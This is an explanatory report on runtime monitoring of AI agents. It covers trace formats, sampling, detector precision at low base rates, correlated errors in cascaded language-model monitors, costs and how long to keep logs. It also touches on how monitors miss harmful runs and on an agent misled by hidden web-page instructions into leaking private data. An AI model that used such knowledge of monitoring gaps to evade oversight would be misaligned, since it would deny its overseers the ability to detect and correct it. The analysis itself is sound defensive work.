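# Data overload in the runtime monitoring of AI systems: filtering, anomaly detection and log retention

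## What AI agents record and how the records are processed

Runtime monitoring of AI systems means recording what a system does while it works and examining those records for faults, misuse and harmful behaviour. The systems discussed here are AI agents. An agent is a large language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, a definition that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) takes from the programmer Simon Willison. The tools may read files, run shell commands, search the web or send mail. The runtime, which is the software around the model, carries out the tool calls and can record each step.

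Telemetry is the logs, measurements and traces that a running system emits about itself. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from first prompt to last action. Each recorded step is an event, and a trace is the ordered record of all the events in a run. A large deployment produces more traces than people can read, so programs select the few that people will see, while cost and privacy rules determine how long the rest are kept. Those choices determine whether anyone notices a harmful run, and what evidence is left if someone becomes suspicious only later.

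*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of surveyed companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21% reported having a mature model for governing them.

### One run and its events

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a program that handles dates. The run might leave ten events:

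1. The prompt: the developer's request, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and descriptions of the available tools.
2. A model call. The output is some reasoning text and a request to run the tests.
3. A tool call. The runtime executes the test command, which returns several screens of errors.
4. A model call. The reasoning text points to an outdated library, and the output requests an installation.
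5. A permission check. The runtime pauses and asks the developer whether the agent may install software. The developer agrees.
6. A tool call: the shell runs the package installer.
7. A network request: the installer downloads the package from a server outside the company.
8. A model call that requests a second test run.
9. A tool call: the tests pass.
10. A model call whose output is a summary for the developer.

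If the package later turns out to be malicious, an investigator will want events 4 to 7. Here is event 6 as a structured record. The values are invented, but the field names under "attributes" come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common telemetry formats.

```json
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e90",
  "span_id": "a6",
  "parent_span_id": "a0",
  "name": "execute_tool shell",
  "start": "2026-09-14T10:22:07.310Z",
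  "end": "2026-09-14T10:22:21.884Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "shell",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_02",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"command": "pip install example-dates"},
    "gen_ai.tool.call.result": "Successfully installed example-dates-2.4"
  }
}
```

OpenTelemetry's word for a record like this is a span, because it has a start and an end. (The project uses "event" for something narrower. Here the word covers any recorded step.)

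A program can use the three identifiers at the top to rebuild the run as a tree. Every span in the run carries the same trace_id, each has its own span_id, and parent_span_id points to the span that started it. The top span covers the whole run and has the operation name invoke_agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls for the agent's identifier, its version and a conversation identifier on that span where they exist. The four model calls ("chat") and three tool calls ("execute_tool") are directly below it. The download is below the installer's span if somebody instrumented the installer and passed the trace_id along.

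The other events fit less neatly. The prompt has no span of its own and is recorded as content in the first model call. Reasoning text goes into the same call's output, if the model provider exposes it. The permission check (event 5) fits worst. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists nine operations, including retrieval and agent creation, but none for a permission check, so an operator who wants one in the trace has to define it. This gap matters because the permission check separates an authorised installation from an unauthorised one. In their survey, Wang and colleagues treat permission information as a separate category that an agent's identity can't replace. They say the log has to contain the permission that determined whether the action could go ahead.

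The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are unfinished. Work on them began in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), by the database vendor Greptime. Early versions created a separate event for every chat message. Version 1.37 gathered the messages into three fields because long conversations had filled the stores with small events that were hard to search. In June 2026 the project moved everything on generative AI into a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that this repository is still labelled "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.

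Older instrumentation is supposed to keep emitting the old format unless a user opts in to the new one. Version 1.37 also renamed the field for the model's provider from gen_ai.system to gen_ai.provider.name, so a search for the new name will miss records that still use the old one. Even so, coding agents use the vocabulary. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, sets many of these fields itself, according to documentation from Honeycomb, a company that sells trace analysis.

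### Why agent traces are large and hard to read

A web server can log a request in one line containing the time, address, status code and duration. Agent events have similar fields, but most of their content is free text, such as questions, retrieved documents, error output and model messages. Two events of the same type may share only their field names, so a rule that counts status codes is of little use. The text can also be too long to store. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that even plain text may exceed a storage system's limits for a single value.

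Much of the text is repeated because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the runtime maintains a message list and sends all of it each time. Pirch and colleagues describe how the runtime appends every model output and tool result to that list before the next call. A sample trace from Greptime shows the repetition across two calls. The first has 1,523 input tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The second has 2,841, of which 1,523 came from the provider's cache, matching the size of the entire first input.

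Total input grows quadratically with the number of model calls. If the first prompt has p tokens and each step adds a tokens, then n model calls carry a total of np + an(n−1)/2 input tokens. For illustration, if the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the four model calls in the date-fixing run would carry 32,000 input tokens, of which 11,000 are distinct. A run with 100 model calls would carry 10.4 million, of which about 203,000 are distinct, so a log that keeps every input in full would store each distinct token about 50 times on average. Caching reduces the computation the model provider needs to process the repeated input, but it doesn't make the log smaller.

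One request from the developer produced ten events, and nobody fixed that number in advance. Agents can also start other agents. An account of running agents in production on the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) site describes traces in which a sub-agent's work is nested under the parent's trace, so that a reader can follow the delegation. This works only if the identifiers are passed across every boundary. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools, the agent and the tool server produce two unconnected traces by default, as Greptime explains. Both sides have to pass the trace context along to connect them.

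Agents' normal behaviour also varies. Many agents can load "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do a kind of task. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. The next agent to meet that failing test might edit the code and install nothing. Server monitoring relies heavily on the assumption that healthy requests look alike. Because this assumption doesn't hold for agents, a change from earlier behaviour is weak evidence of a problem.

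The volume of telemetry that agents produce in practice is harder to establish than the reasons for it. The CNCF account describes "many agents running hundreds of sessions daily", too many for its team to review by hand, but it doesn't name the operator or count events or bytes. Greptime states that a model call produces far more telemetry than a web request but gives no measurement. The closest figure in the standards work is the recommended scale for recording tokens per operation, which runs from 1 to about 67 million. That is the range the designers wanted to allow for, and it doesn't show what is typical. The case that agent telemetry is bulkier than server logs therefore rests on how agents work, and this evidence doesn't support an estimate of how many times bulkier it is.

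### From collection to deletion

Records of an agent's activity pass through collection, redaction, sampling, scoring, alerting, triage, storage and deletion. The order varies, and some teams score traces only after storing them. Information lost at collection, redaction, sampling or deletion usually can't be recovered, because no other copy exists. Errors in scoring, alerting and triage mostly cause records to be overlooked, and an investigator can still find those records for as long as they are stored.

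The first gaps in collection appear where nobody has written the code to record the data. Instrumenting a single agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which describes tests of whether a team of agents can do much of the work under engineers' review. Even good instrumentation omits prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results by default, because the GenAI conventions make them opt-in on the grounds that they are large and often sensitive. Without its last two lines, the record of event 6 would show that a shell command ran for about fifteen seconds, but not which command.

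*Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, departs from that default. It would make recording tool parameters, results, status and retry counts mandatory, and it recommends masking sensitive text. The proposal has no standing as a standard. Investigators would prefer this approach, but privacy officers might not, and operators would have to pay for the storage.

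A second collection point can sometimes fill a gap. The same proposal has gateways record traffic from outside the agent, so a company whose agent failed to log event 7 might still find the download in its network records. Records can also be lost in delivery. The CNCF account recommends holding spans in memory and sending them in batches so that the agent never waits for the logging system. It openly accepts that telemetry will be lost whenever the trace store is unreachable. Saving a copy to local disk and sending it once the connection returns would prevent most of that loss, and the Chinese proposal lists this as an option.

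Redaction removes passwords, personal data and other sensitive text. The CNCF team redacts text before writing it to the log, because people will search the log during incident reviews and should not find live credentials there. Text removed this early cannot be recovered, including any that would have shown which credential an agent sent where. Truncating long messages also loses text permanently, and the choice of what to remove is less deliberate. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference on the span. A few investigators can then read the sensitive text, while most staff work without seeing it.

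Sampling keeps some traces and drops the rest, either at the start of a run (head sampling) or after it ends (tail sampling). A head sampler has to choose before the agent has done its work. For sampling, the conventions want the operation, the provider, the model and the server's address and port to be available at the start of a model call, but none of these fields describes what the agent goes on to do. A dropped trace cannot be recovered, although the text of the run can survive if the operator has set up separate content storage, because that upload should happen whatever the sampler chose. An investigator would then have the conversation but not the tree of spans that put it in order.

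Scoring gives each remaining trace a number or a label. The scorer may be a fixed rule, a second language model or an anomaly detector, which learns what normal traces look like and measures how far a new one departs from them. The CNCF team checks duration, cost, number of tool calls, loops and wasted tokens. These checks are good for detecting a stuck agent, but the date-fixing run would pass all of them even with a malicious package in event 6, because installing a malicious package takes about as much time and money as installing a safe one.

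Detectors that learn from behaviour need a baseline. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises collecting two to four weeks of data, such as which tools an agent chooses and how often it hands a task to a human. It also advises updating the baseline on a rolling basis, because a fixed one will eventually flag every day as abnormal. The advice is reasonable, but the guidance includes no test results and does not mention that a rolling baseline can come to treat gradual deterioration as normal. A wrong score does no permanent harm to the record, because anyone can score the trace again with a better detector.

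An alert notifies a person or a second program that an event or trace needs attention, and it is usually sent when a score crosses a threshold. Runs that score below the threshold stay in the store unread. According to the CNCF account, an agent in a tight loop can use up its budget in the seconds before an alert arrives. The account therefore treats hard limits on repeated calls as the first line of defence and alerts as the second.

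Triage sorts alerts by urgency before anyone investigates them. AWS proposes automated investigation for performance problems, human review for odd behaviour and immediate escalation for anything relevant to security. It warns that teams who treat every anomaly as equally urgent end up ignoring real problems. An alert that was sent to the wrong queue, or that a tired analyst closed too soon, can be reopened only if someone has a reason to go back to it and the trace still exists.

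That last condition depends on how records are stored and when they are deleted. Records in hot storage can be searched immediately. Cold storage is cheaper, but an operator has to restore records from it before searching them, which takes time but loses no data. Operators delete a record at the end of its retention period, the length of time they keep it, and can then recover it only from a backup or another party's copy. Content stored separately may have a shorter retention period than the spans that refer to it, in which case the investigator finds a complete tree of events that refers to deleted content.

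### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Three measures describe how well a detector separates bad runs from harmless ones. The example below uses made-up counts of 1,000 runs, 50 of which are harmful or faulty, so the base rate (the share of bad runs) is 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All runs | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

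Recall is the share of bad runs that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. So about 70% of alerts are false alarms, even though the detector is right about 90% of harmless runs. The share of false alarms rises as bad runs become rarer.

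Operators who review only the flagged runs, as the CNCF team does, don't see this whole table. They learn which flags were justified, so they can calculate precision, but they can't calculate recall because the ten missed runs are among the 865 that nobody opened. To estimate the number of missed runs, someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged traces before the retention period ends.

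## What calculation shows about rare events, reading costs and storage

The example detector's precision of about 30% depended on a base rate of 5%, and bad runs are probably much rarer than that in real deployments. For illustration, suppose a fleet of agents makes 100,000 runs a day, one of which is bad. Each run has 50 events of 10 KB, so the fleet writes 50 GB of records a day. These figures are invented, and an operator with better ones can use them in the same formulas.

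### Precision when one run in 100,000 is bad

Write b for the base rate, q for recall and f for the false positive rate. A share qb of all runs are bad and flagged, and a share f(1 − b) are harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts:

precision = qb / (qb + f(1 − b))

Suppose the fleet's detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On an average day it flags 0.9 bad runs and 1,000 harmless ones, so precision is 0.09%, or one real alert in about 1,100. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 0.1%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise it to 0.9%. For at least half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag no more than one harmless run in 111,000.

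*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this calculation to software that looks for intrusions in computer records. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson's hypothetical site had a few dozen users, 1,000,000 audit records a day and two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, precision is 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, it is 58%. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

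Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. That conclusion rests partly on mathematics and partly on his judgement that a security officer who finds half the alarms false will start to ignore them all. He had no experiments on security staff to go on. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer journal version of 2000, draws on studies of operators in power stations and mills, and compares the requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors all had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few other detectors came close, but the signature-based ones among them caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them.

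The same calculation applies to newer detectors. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, projected the load on a web service with ten million requests a day, one in a thousand of them an attack. That base rate is 100 times the fleet's. Their first reader was Jev, a hosted "decision model" that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question instead of text. Jev would send 60,507 requests a day to a slower second reader and raise 30,969 false alarms directly, while letting through 248 of the 10,000 attacks. ModernBERT, a smaller model they trained without examples of this type of attack, would raise 2,664 false alarms but let through 6,509 attacks.

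A 1% false positive rate per run is already bad, but 1% per event is much worse, because any of a run's 50 events can trigger an alert. If errors on different events are independent, the detector flags 39% of harmless runs (1 − 0.99^50). To stay at 1% per run, it could flag only about one in 5,000 harmless events. A vendor's false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the buyer knows whether it refers to events, runs or users.

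The number of alerts determines how many analysts are needed. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, assumes that one analyst handles 12 alerts an hour. At that rate the fleet's alerts take 83 hours a day to review, so more than ten people on eight-hour shifts would find 0.9 bad runs a day between them. Five minutes per alert is optimistic, since one of these runs contains 500 KB of text, about as much as a novel. In Erbacher's own example, which counts network packets, 2.5 TB of traffic a day (a figure from 2011) with 0.37% of packets falsely flagged would require nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Counting single packets gives close to the worst possible result, and he accepts that counting whole sessions would give a less extreme one.

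Common performance measures hide the problem. A detector that never flags anything classifies about 99.999% of the fleet's runs correctly, while the 90%-recall detector manages only about 99%. Erbacher rejects accuracy as a measure for this reason, since nearly all of it comes from correctly ignoring harmless traffic. He also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. For the fleet's detector, three of those definitions give 1% (the share of harmless runs flagged), 99.9% (the share of alerts that are false) and 10% (the share of bad runs missed).

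Benchmarks also distort precision because their designers include many bad cases. If half the test runs were bad, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids this by reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate instead of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. This is the right kind of measure, but the paper allows a false positive rate of up to 10%, which would mean 10,000 false alerts a day for the fleet.

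A stricter version fixes the number of false alarms that people will read. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, did this in a simulation of a large company's infrastructure. Simple signature rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. A method that combined weak signals and gave less weight to rules that fire often found 49% with a limit of ten. Canale then multiplied the simulated people and traffic by ten and kept the limit at ten. Recall for one of the better pipelines fell from 62% to 32%, because there was ten times as much noise but the same limit on false alarms. The simulation assumes ideal logging, so real results would probably be worse.

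*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly when attackers are rare, and ignoring all signals, which makes the detector useless.

### Two monitors in series

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a second monitor checks only the runs that the first one flagged, and people see an alert only if both flag the run. Suppose each monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, the cascade's recall is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and its false positive rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The fleet then produces about ten false alerts a day instead of 1,000, and precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%.

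This works because each stage multiplies the odds that a run is bad by q/f, here 90. The odds start at 1 to 99,999, rise to 1 to 1,111 after one stage and reach about 1 to 12 after two. A third independent stage would raise them to about 7 to 1, a precision of 88%, but would lower recall to 73%.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, derives the same products but warns that they assume independent stages, an assumption routinely violated in practice. Two stages that use the same model with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, and the review calls such a pair "one detector with extra latency".

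The effect can be calculated. Let ρ be the correlation between the two monitors' yes-or-no verdicts on runs of the same kind. Both flag a harmless run with probability f² + ρf(1 − f), and both flag a bad run with probability q² + ρq(1 − q). For the fleet:

| Correlation ρ | Recall | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 10 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 109 | 0.75% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 505 | 0.17% |
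| 0.77 | 88% | 772 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 90% | 1,000 | 0.09% |

Correlation between the two monitors raises recall a little, because the second is more likely to flag a bad run that the first one caught. But it severely reduces precision, since a correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the false alerts by eleven. Authorised security tests can easily produce a correlation this large, because they look like attacks to almost any reader and both monitors will flag them.

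The value of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which measured how closely the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini matched on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Because the study measured errors in forecasts rather than in verdicts on traces, that row of the table is only a rough indication of how two language models in series might behave. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between models that were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity increased with capability, so two better models may be less independent of each other than two weaker ones.

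*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a proof by Chen that, with three or more models, pairwise correlation cannot determine how often the whole pool fails together. Suppose three monitors watch the fleet, each with a 1% false positive rate, and every pair is uncorrelated. If all three were fully independent, they would produce 0.1 false alerts a day. But with the same pairwise correlations, they would produce ten a day if the third monitor always flagged any harmless run that the other two wrongly flagged.

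An operator who cares more about recall can alert when either of two monitors flags a run. If the monitors' errors were independent, recall would be 99%, with about 1,990 false alerts a day. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, recall would be 94.5%.

An operator needs to know how the second stage performs on the cases that the first stage passes to it. Canale measured this with a language model that read the alerts from an earlier stage. The model removed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also removed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks that the earlier stage had detected. With a second stage like that, the fleet would have about 100 false alerts a day and overall recall of 50–62%, well below the 81% in the textbook calculation. Canale's remedy was a fixed policy that limits which alerts the model may close. With this policy, the model missed none of the 25 attacks that the policy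 left it to classify in three simulated periods, but it missed four in three new simulated periods.

### Reading costs more than storing

One day's records take up 50 gigabytes, which is little to store but a lot to read. At four bytes per token, a reasonable guess for English text, they come to 12.5 billion tokens, or 125,000 per run. Code and identifiers usually need more tokens per byte, so the true count could be higher.

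Kisielewicz and colleagues list the prices of three hosted decision models, all released in September or October 2026. The storage price and the price of the larger model in the table below are assumptions.

| Use of one day's records | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store for 30 days | $0.001 per GB per day (assumed) | $1.50 |
| Store for a year | $0.001 per GB per day (assumed) | $18.25 |
| Read once with Clef-flash | $0.038 per million tokens | $475 |
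| Read once with Jev | $0.042 per million tokens | $525 |
| Read once with Clef | $0.24 per million tokens | $3,000 |
| Read once with a larger model | $3 per million tokens (assumed) | $37,500 |

Reading the records once with the cheapest model costs 26 times as much as storing them for a year. Hot storage with a search index costs more than plain files, but it would have to cost 26 times the assumed storage price to match the cheapest reading. An operator can therefore afford to keep many records that it can't afford to read, and can read a small part of them later if it suspects a problem.

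The low reading prices are no evidence that these models could judge a whole trace. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested them on short web requests, with about 600 tokens per call for Jev, and a fleet run is about 200 times as long.

A cascade reduces the bill for the larger model. If Clef-flash reads everything for $475 a day and passes on 1% of runs, the larger model reads 125 million tokens for $375. The total is $850 a day, compared with $37,500 for the larger model alone. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) shows that adding a cheap stage in front of a single expensive one saves money when the share of cases the cheap stage settles exceeds the ratio of its cost to the expensive stage's cost. In the fleet, that ratio is 1.3% and the cheap stage settles 99% of cases, so the condition is easily met. This can change if traffic shifts towards cases that the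 cheap stage can't settle.

The cheaper stage of a cascade can account for most of the total cost because it reads everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade for Anthropic's models in which the first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the total cost. The operator sets thresholds to control how much traffic is escalated. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), only inputs that score between two thresholds go on to a language model.

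Conventional detectors are cheaper still. Canale puts their computing cost at under $0.0003 per million events, or a fraction of a cent a day for the fleet's five million events. But those detectors read structured server events, and most of an agent event is free text.

Human review remains the largest expense if many alerts are false. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 83 hours of daily review cost about $4,200, nearly nine times as much as the cheapest machine reading. Reviewing ten false alerts a day would take less than an hour.

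### How long to keep the records

Some incidents come to light only after weeks or months, when a customer complains or an outside researcher finds leaked data. Suppose that an undiscovered incident has the same chance of discovery every day, however old it is. The discovery delay then follows an exponential distribution with some mean, m days. If the operator deletes records after W days, the records of an incident survive until its discovery with probability

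1 − exp(−W/m)

With a mean delay of 60 days, a 30-day retention period preserves the evidence in 39% of cases, a 90-day period in 78% and a 180-day period in 95%.

A longer period costs more. If the fleet writes V gigabytes a day and storage costs c per gigabyte per day, a store that holds W days of records costs cVW a day. Let r be the number of incidents per day whose investigation depends on old records, and L the loss when those records are gone. The total daily cost is

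cVW + rL exp(−W/m)

One more day of retention adds cV to the first term and takes about (rL/m) exp(−W/m) off the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

W = m ln(rL / (mcV))

If rL is smaller than mcV, the logarithm is negative and the cheapest policy is to keep nothing.

The loss L is hard to estimate. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list activity logs among the things investigators need to test explanations of an incident. Suppose an agent sent private data to a stranger. Investigators might use a log to tell whether hidden instructions on a web page caused this or whether the agent misunderstood its user. Without the log, the cause may go unfixed and lead to another incident, so L should include the loss from that incident as well as from the failed investigation.

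For the fleet, suppose that one incident a year depends on old records and that not having them costs $100,000. Then rL is $274 a day. With m = 60 days and the storage price above, mcV is $3, and the best retention period is 60 × ln(91.3), or about 271 days. Storage then costs $13.50 a day, and the remaining expected loss is $3 a day. Because the best period depends on the logarithm of L, a bad guess at L does limited harm. Doubling L adds 42 days to the period, and multiplying it by ten adds 138.

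Storage is rarely the only cost of holding data. Prompts and tool results contain personal and confidential material, which someone could steal or a court could demand. Let h be the expected cost of this exposure per day, for each day of records held. The formula becomes

W = m ln(rL / (m(cV + h)))

Suppose that the chance of a breach of the log store is 1% a year and that a breach costs $36,500 for every day of records in it. Then h is $1, which is twenty times the storage cost of five cents, and the best retention period drops from 271 days to 88. If h is more than about $4.50, the best period is zero. When h is much larger than the storage cost, cheaper storage makes little difference. With h at $1, a 90% cut in the storage price adds less than three days to the 88. If the law sets a minimum retention period, W must be at least that long, whatever the formula gives.

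The mean delay, m, is the least reliable number in this calculation. Unlike L, it multiplies the logarithm, so an error in m changes the retention period almost in proportion. With no privacy cost, m = 120 would give 459 days instead of 271. There is also no obvious figure to use for agents. Kisielewicz and colleagues cite a study by Bilge and Dumitraş in which zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before its disclosure, lasted 312 days on average. If agent incidents took that long to discover, 30 days of records would preserve the evidence in 9% of cases and 180 days in 44%. But that study is from 2012 and did not measure how long agent incidents take to discover.

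An operator's own incident history can also mislead, because deleting records early hides the incidents that take longer to discover and makes a short retention period look justified. Suppose incidents take 60 days to discover on average, but the operator deletes records after 30 days and can confirm only the incidents it discovers before then. The average delay among the confirmed incidents will be about 14 days. Using 14 days instead of 60 in the storage-only formula gives a retention period of 84 days instead of 271.

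The assumption that delays are exponentially distributed is also doubtful, because alerts expose some incidents within hours, while others surface only when an outsider notices something much later. If half the incidents have a mean delay of 5 days and half a mean of 115, the overall mean is still 60. Thirty days of records would then preserve the evidence in 61% of cases instead of 39%, but 180 days would preserve it in only 90% instead of 95%. Nearly all the benefit of the longer period comes from the slower half, which the overall mean doesn't show.

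### Keeping only the flagged traces

Many operators would rather keep the suspicious runs and drop the rest. Suppose the fleet keeps every flagged run and a random share s of the others. Until the retention period ends, the evidence of a bad run survives with probability

q + (1 − q)s

With 90% recall and a 1% random sample, the store keeps the records of 90.1% of bad runs and takes in about 1 GB a day instead of 50. It keeps records for every bad run the detector flags, but for only 1% of the bad runs the detector misses. The detector misses about 36 of the fleet's 365 bad runs a year, and on average the records of fewer than one of those remain.

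The runs the detector misses are also the ones most likely to need old records. If someone reads the alert on a flagged run, the investigation starts early, while the evidence is still available. When an incident surfaces months later through a complaint, it is often because the detector missed it. In that case, the investigator's chance of finding the trace is close to s, whatever the detector's stated recall. The exception is a run that was flagged but whose alert nobody read, because its records are still in the store. With 1,000 false alerts a day, there may be many such runs.

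Whether selective retention saves money depends on the privacy cost. If storage is the only cost of keeping records, keeping them all is cheaper. Dropping 98% of them saves about $13 a day over a 271-day period, but it adds $27 a day to the expected loss if the incidents that require old records are a random sample of bad runs, and $268 a day if they are all runs the detector missed.

With the $1 privacy cost, selective retention can become the cheaper policy. Keeping everything for the best period, 88 days, costs about $156 a day in storage, exposure and expected loss. If the exposure shrinks in proportion to the data, selective retention costs about $35 a day when the incidents are a random sample and about $273 when the detector missed them all. The two policies break even when the detector missed about 55% of the incidents that need old records. An operator would have to know that share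 to choose between them, and can't work it out from the flagged runs alone. Raising the random sampling rate s from 1% to 10% makes the store more than five times as large and still leaves nine in ten of the missed runs without records.

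## Experiments on sampling and compressing traces

Nearly all controlled tests of trace reduction use systems built from microservices, small programs that each do part of the work for a request. Many large websites are built this way, and operators of large websites had to decide which traces to keep long before anyone ran agents. One request can pass through dozens of microservices and leave a trace with the same tree structure as an agent's. The test results apply to agents only where the two kinds of trace are alike.

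### Head sampling and tail sampling

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described Google's tracing system after more than two years in production. Dapper used head sampling, and its first version recorded about one request in 1,024, chosen at random, and nothing for the rest.

Google sampled traces mainly to avoid slowing its services. On a web search cluster, tracing every request raised average latency by 16.3% and cut throughput by 1.5%. Tracing one in 16 raised latency by 2.1%, which was within the experimental error, and tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The sampled traces still came to more than a terabyte a day, so Dapper sampled them again before central storage. It converted each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept a span only if its trace's number was below a threshold. All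 spans in a trace share an identifier, so Dapper kept or dropped each trace whole. If it had sampled spans independently at 1%, a ten-span trace would have had a 1 in 10^20 chance of being kept whole.

This rule protects an agent's trace only if every part of the run has the same identifier. If an agent and an MCP server produce unconnected traces, a 1% sampler keeps both halves of the run once in 10,000 runs.

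Sigelman and colleagues argued that heavy sampling does little harm in a busy service, because any pattern worth noticing will recur thousands of times. If a pattern occurs k times and the sampler keeps a share s of traces, the chance of keeping at least one example is 1 − (1 − s)^k. At a sampling rate of one in 1,024, that chance is 99% for a pattern that occurs 5,000 times and 0.1% for one that occurs once. The argument works for a slow database query, but a harmful agent run may happen only once.

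They also wrote that a service with dozens of requests a second can trace them all with an acceptable slowdown. The example fleet's 100,000 runs a day come to little more than one a second, so by this reasoning it doesn't need to sample to stay fast. But its events average 10 KB, while Dapper's spans averaged 426 bytes because Google left out the contents of requests. An agent operator who samples is more likely to be doing so to reduce storage, privacy risk or the work of reading traces.

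With tail sampling, every service sends all its spans to a collector, which groups them by trace identifier, waits for the trace to finish and then applies a rule. Suppose that one run a day in the fleet fails like this:

1. A customer asks a support agent for a refund on a $40 order.
2. A model call requests the order record.
3. The order database returns the record.
4. A model call requests the refund.
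5. The payment service issues the refund, but its reply gets lost and the tool call times out after 30 seconds.
6. A model call requests the refund again.
7. The payment service issues a second refund.
8. A model call requests the account balance.
9. The accounting service returns an error, because the refunds exceed the price of the order.
10. A model call tells the customer that the refund is complete.

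A head sampler set to 1% draws a random number at event 1. If the number is 0.417, which is above 0.01, the runtime records none of the ten events. If one such failure occurs each day, there is a 74% chance that the store holds no example after 30 days.

Now suppose a tail sampler keeps every trace that contains an error or a tool call longer than 20 seconds, plus 1% of the rest. It holds the ten events until the run ends, finds the timeout at event 5 and the error at event 9, and keeps the whole trace. The drawback is that the agents have to record and send every event of every run, including those the collector will discard.

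### Collecting a trace after a symptom appears

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, tried to get the selectivity of tail sampling at close to the cost of head sampling. They call their method retroactive sampling and compare it to a car's dashboard camera, which saves its recent footage only after a jolt. Their system, Hindsight, works as follows:

1. Each service writes its spans to a fixed amount of local memory and sends nothing.
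2. As the request moves on, each machine notes the address of the machine before it.
3. If a service detects a symptom, such as an exception or an unusually long delay, it fires a trigger with the trace identifier.
4. A coordinator follows the stored addresses to every machine that handled the request, and each machine sends in its part of the trace.
5. When the memory fills up, each machine overwrites the oldest traces that no trigger has claimed.

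The test used a 93-service benchmark modelled on traffic at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, with 1% of requests marked at random as rare cases.

| Method | Rare traces kept complete | Highest network traffic | Loss of peak throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | about 1% | 1.4 MB/s | negligible |
| Tail sampling | about 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s | 14% |
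| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | 2.6 MB/s | under 3.5% |

Tail sampling failed under load because the collector couldn't keep up and the services dropped spans. At the highest load, 98.8% of the traces it captured were incomplete, so it kept fewer complete rare traces than head sampling did. When Zhang and colleagues made the services wait for the collector to accept each span, tail sampling captured up to 47 of about 60 rare traces a second, but peak throughput fell by 42%.

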